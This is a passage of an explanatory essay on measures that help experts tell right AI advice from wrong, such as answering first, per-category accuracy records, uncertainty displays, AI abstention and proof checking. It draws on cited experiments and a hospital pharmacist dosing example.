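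She could use that hour to ask a colleague. If a second pharmacist, also right 90% of the time, independently agrees with her, the odds shift to about 5 to 3 against the software. They shift less if the two pharmacists tend to make the same mistakes, and not at all if the colleague just repeats the software's answer.

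## What keeps judgment tied to the content of advice

An intervention is useful if it widens the gap between how often experts accept correct AI advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Counting only how much wrong advice they reject can mislead, because they may be rejecting more advice of every kind.

The gap between how often experts accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice can mislead when both rates fall. In the signal detection model, an expert who accepts 90% of right advice and 71% of wrong advice tells them apart about as well as one who accepts 64% and 35%. The second expert has a larger gap (29 points against 19) only because she is more reluctant to accept any advice. The best evidence that a measure works is therefore a gap that grows while acceptance of right advice holds steady.

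### Answering before seeing the advice

An expert who records her own answer first can compare it with the system's, and she is more likely to notice when she has no answer. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who see AI advice become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong. In one experiment with 876 people, automatically displayed advice lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points when nothing was at stake and about 13 when something was.

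Answering first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists do a similar job.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers. They looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system gave suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of the time it was wrong about which ingredient had the most carbohydrate. Some participants saw the suggestions at once. Others had to answer before seeing them, click a button to see them, or wait 30 seconds for them.

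The table combines the three forcing steps. The rates for right advice are estimates worked out from the published averages.

| Decision | When the suggestion appeared | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove | At once | 72% | 64% | 8 points |
| Ingredient to remove | After a forcing step | 67% | 48% | 19 points |
| Both choices together | At once | 46% | 30% | 16 points |
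| Both choices together | After a forcing step | 41% | 26% | 15 points |

For the first choice, the forcing steps widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice, mostly by reducing acceptance of wrong advice. For the whole decision, they reduced acceptance of both by about the same amount. Overall accuracy barely changed because people avoided some wrong answers but lost some right ones. The steps prevented less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions. When the system was wrong, 8% of people who saw its suggestion immediately removed the right ingredient, compared with 27% of people given a forcing step and 49% of people with no AI.

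The three steps did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to think that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds. The benefits went mainly to people who like effortful thinking.

In a later experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 online workers all answered questions before seeing a language model's advice. Some saw the plain advice, and others saw it with one of three changes. The table shows how they responded on two hard logic questions when the advice contradicted their first answer.

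| Form of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With reasons but no stated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

In the first row, people who had already committed to their own answer still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, so answering first can give little protection. Only the reminder improved the ratio of the two rates by a statistically significant amount. It did not do so on the experiment's other task, guessing the number of beans in a jar, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

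Evidence from professional settings is mixed too. In an experiment on psychiatric judgments of violence risk, reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 participants. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts first assessed pathology cases without AI, then moved about halfway towards its advice, giving it an average weight of 0.51. They moved further under time pressure. A weight near 0.5 can be sensible, but the advice clearly still influenced these experts.

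Answering first could even make blanket discounting worse, because people are reluctant to give up an answer they have chosen. Berger and colleagues' comparison suggests letting someone else settle disagreements. A second person would have accepted far more of the advice than the person who had already answered, but the gap would have been only slightly wider (18 points rather than 14).

Writing down reasons as well might help more. If the pharmacist has written "20 milligrams, because the patient's kidneys are weak", she can check whether the software's reasons for 40 take kidney function into account. Neither the meal experiment nor the logic experiment tested this, so it is still a guess.

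The time required is easier to estimate. Suppose the pharmacist needs three minutes to work out a dose. Working out the doses for 100 prescriptions a day would take her five hours, which uses up most of the time the software was meant to save. If she did this for only ten, chosen at random, it would take half an hour and still provide independent answers for measuring both her accuracy and the software's.

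### A record for each type of case

Feedback can make people less careful if all they learn is that a system is usually right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students accepted more wrong answers once they knew the chatbot had a good record. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people who received both feedback and payment were still less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A record broken down by type of case can show an expert where she needs to be careful.

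The software that is 98% accurate overall, but right on only 35 of 50 dialysis prescriptions, shows how much this could help. Suppose the pharmacist follows it for everyone except dialysis patients, whose doses she works out herself. In every 1,000 prescriptions, she follows 945 of its 980 right recommendations (96%) and 5 of its 20 wrong ones (25%). The difference between those rates is 71 points, and she achieves it without reading any of the software's arguments. She is still judging the source, but her trust in its advice now depends on the kind of patient.

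The ten or so dialysis cases in the hospital's audit would probably have been enough evidence for this. The chance of at least two errors in ten cases is 85% if the software is right on 70% of such cases, and below 2% if it is right on 98%.

An auditor who checks many types of case will sometimes find several errors in one type by chance. If she checks ten cases of each of 20 types, there is about a 28% chance that at least one type will show two or more errors, even if the software is 98% accurate on all of them. She should therefore check a fresh batch of that type before telling anyone to distrust the software on it. Checking 30 more dialysis prescriptions, at three minutes each, would take an hour and a half. Finding 30 by random sampling would mean checking about 600 prescriptions, which would take 30 hours.

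This method depends on someone thinking of the right categories. A breakdown by kidney function won't reveal errors that instead affect patients who take two particular drugs together. Whether experts who receive such a breakdown would follow it also remains to be tested.

### Practice with right and wrong arguments

Experts might also learn to judge AI arguments by reading many of them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot misjudged in testing, so the chatbot was meant to argue only for right answers.

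The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items discussed. But when participants judged new items alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from participants accepting more fake items as real, while their accuracy on real items stayed about the same.

This does not prove that the chatbot damaged anyone's skills, because no comparison group judged the news for four weeks without AI, and participants may have been tired after talking to the chatbot. At the start of the last session, before any conversation, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could be chance. It is safer to conclude that two hours of sessions with a chatbot that argued for the truth produced no measurable improvement. Even so, eighteen participants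 who began sceptical of the chatbot came to feel that it was teaching them.

The kind of conversation may affect how well people judge. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though not during the conversation. But Rani and colleagues examined many conversational tactics, so a few such correlations would appear by chance.

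Because the chatbot argued for the truth, participants had no practice at catching a wrong argument. Cases with known errors would give them that practice. A trainer could take old prescriptions whose correct doses are known, attach a persuasive recommendation to each, and tell the pharmacist after every decision whether she was right. The nearest evidence comes from *inoculation*, in which people see weakened examples of misleading techniques before they encounter real ones. Rani and colleagues call this approach promising but note that trainers have to anticipate the technique and that the benefit often doesn't carry over to other kinds of misinformation. A pharmacist who has practised on mistaken units might still miss a dangerous combination of drugs.

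The practice cases also need to include correct advice. If most of the recommendations are wrong, an expert can score well by rejecting everything, and may take that habit back to software that is nearly always right. With ten right and ten wrong, rejecting everything and accepting everything both score 50%, so she can do better only by telling right advice from wrong. Twenty cases a month would take her about an hour, plus the trainer's time to write convincing mistakes.

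### Showing doubt, or saying nothing

A system could also help by showing a confidence level for each answer. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, had 30 pharmacists check whether bottles contained the right pills. An AI system that was 82% accurate advised them on 100 bottles, and they learned the correct answer after each decision. Half of them also saw a chart of 50 estimates of the probability that the system had identified the pills correctly. Confidence was high when the estimates were high and close together, and low when they were widely spread.

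Pharmacists with the chart trusted the system more by the end. Their trust also rose more when it approved a correct bottle and fell more when it approved a wrong one. But when the system correctly rejected a wrong bottle, trust rose among pharmacists without the chart and fell among those with it. In most of these cases, the chart showed a wide spread, so the pharmacists who saw it seem to have trusted the system less because it was unsure, even though it had caught a dangerous mistake.

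Kim and colleagues measured trust, not the accuracy of the pharmacists' decisions, so their results can't show whether the chart widened the gap. In the logic experiment, highlighting uncertain words mostly made people accept less advice of every kind, and it also made them spend longer on the advice. The highlights marked words the model had been unlikely to choose, which is not the same as marking doubt about the answer.

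Even a well-understood display of uncertainty helps only if errors are concentrated among the cases marked uncertain. Suppose the dosing software makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations and marks 100 of the recommendations as uncertain. If 15 of the errors are among those 100, the pharmacist can review most of the errors in five hours, instead of spending 50 hours checking every recommendation. If the errors are spread at random, she will see only about two of them in those five hours. She remains exposed to errors in high-confidence recommendations, and these may come with the most convincing reasons.

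Some systems go further and withhold advice when they are unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment on how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI system would advise only when its input was valuable, and the system withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two, and nobody learned which answers were correct.

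The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The researchers counted the roughly 30% with the highest self-ratings as experts. The table shows the results for the last two decisions.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: advice accepted | 38% | 53% |
| Self-rated experts: final answers correct | 78% | 87% |
| Everyone else: advice accepted | 73% | 68% |
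| Everyone else: final answers correct | 90% | 85% |
| All participants: final answers correct | 87% | 86% |

Withholding advice seems to have stopped self-rated experts from losing interest. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% when the system always gave advice, but rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, when it sometimes withheld it. They also reported less mental effort in dealing with the advice.

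Accuracy improved for the self-rated experts but not for participants as a whole. Even the experts' nine-point advantage overstates the effect, because experts in the withheld-advice group were already more accurate before they saw the advice (71% against 65%). They gained 16 points from first answer to last, compared with 13 for experts in the other group. In a statistical model that adjusted for first answers, withholding advice still helped self-rated experts more than other participants, but this analysis was exploratory.

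All the advice in the experiment was right, so the experiment can't show whether these people would have rejected wrong advice. The system also chose at random when to stay silent, so the self-rated experts accepted more advice without any evidence that it had improved. If a real system's silence has the same effect, it could stop experts from discounting all advice but make them more likely to accept wrong advice. A system that stays silent when it is likely to be wrong would make fewer mistakes, but experts would be no better at catching the rest.

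On the middle four decisions, people spent an average of 23 seconds on their final answer when the system sometimes withheld advice, compared with 43 seconds when it always gave advice. But the people who sometimes got no advice also missed good advice, and got 83% of those decisions right instead of 91%.

### Checks that persuasive wording cannot influence

An expert who reads only the system's reasons is checking its argument with material the system selected. She can avoid this by looking at the evidence herself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, along with the documents behind them. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the system was right. But those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less tended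 to use the documents more. If the same happens as an expert's trust grows, she may stop consulting the evidence when she finds the system's explanations most persuasive. However, the experiment compared different people and did not track changes in anyone's trust.

People also skip checks that take too much effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, describe a medical prediction tool that shows the similar patients on which each prediction is based. Its developers liked this feature, but most other users ignored it.

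Mathematics has a check that takes little effort to run and whose result doesn't depend on the author's tone or reputation. In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unless the checker has a bug, it rejects any wrong step. It also rejects a true statement if the proof has a gap, but the author can repair the gap and try again.

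Automatic proof checking avoids the false alarms that made an expert's own checking useless with very accurate systems. Once a proof passes the check, nobody has to judge its steps, no matter how good or bad the system that wrote it is.

However, the checker verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement is what people intended. Suppose the supplier of the dosing software proves that it never recommends more than 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The formal statement treats the number in the weight field as kilograms, but the hospital enters pounds. For a patient who weighs 70 kilograms, or about 154 pounds, the software could recommend 770 milligrams, more than twice the safe limit of 350, even though the proof is valid. Someone who understands both the formal language and the hospital has to read the statement and notice the mistake.

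A computer can usually check a formal proof in seconds or minutes. Translating a long proof into formal language used to take experts months or years, but AI systems can now do much of that work. A person still has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, though this usually takes far less time than reading the whole proof. Most professional advice can't be written as a formal proof, because no formal rules settle questions such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour.

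An author can also have a correct, checked proof without understanding it. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules for 2027 still allow authors to use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.

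The rule tests something that neither a proof checker nor a good track record can show. An author could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, so the test is not strict, though unexpected questions would be harder to prepare for. There is also no evidence yet that the rule helps reviewers tell sound papers from unsound ones, and it takes up both authors' and reviewers' time. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. If three reviewers watched a 20-minute video for each submission, they would spend a total of 1,665 hours watching videos.
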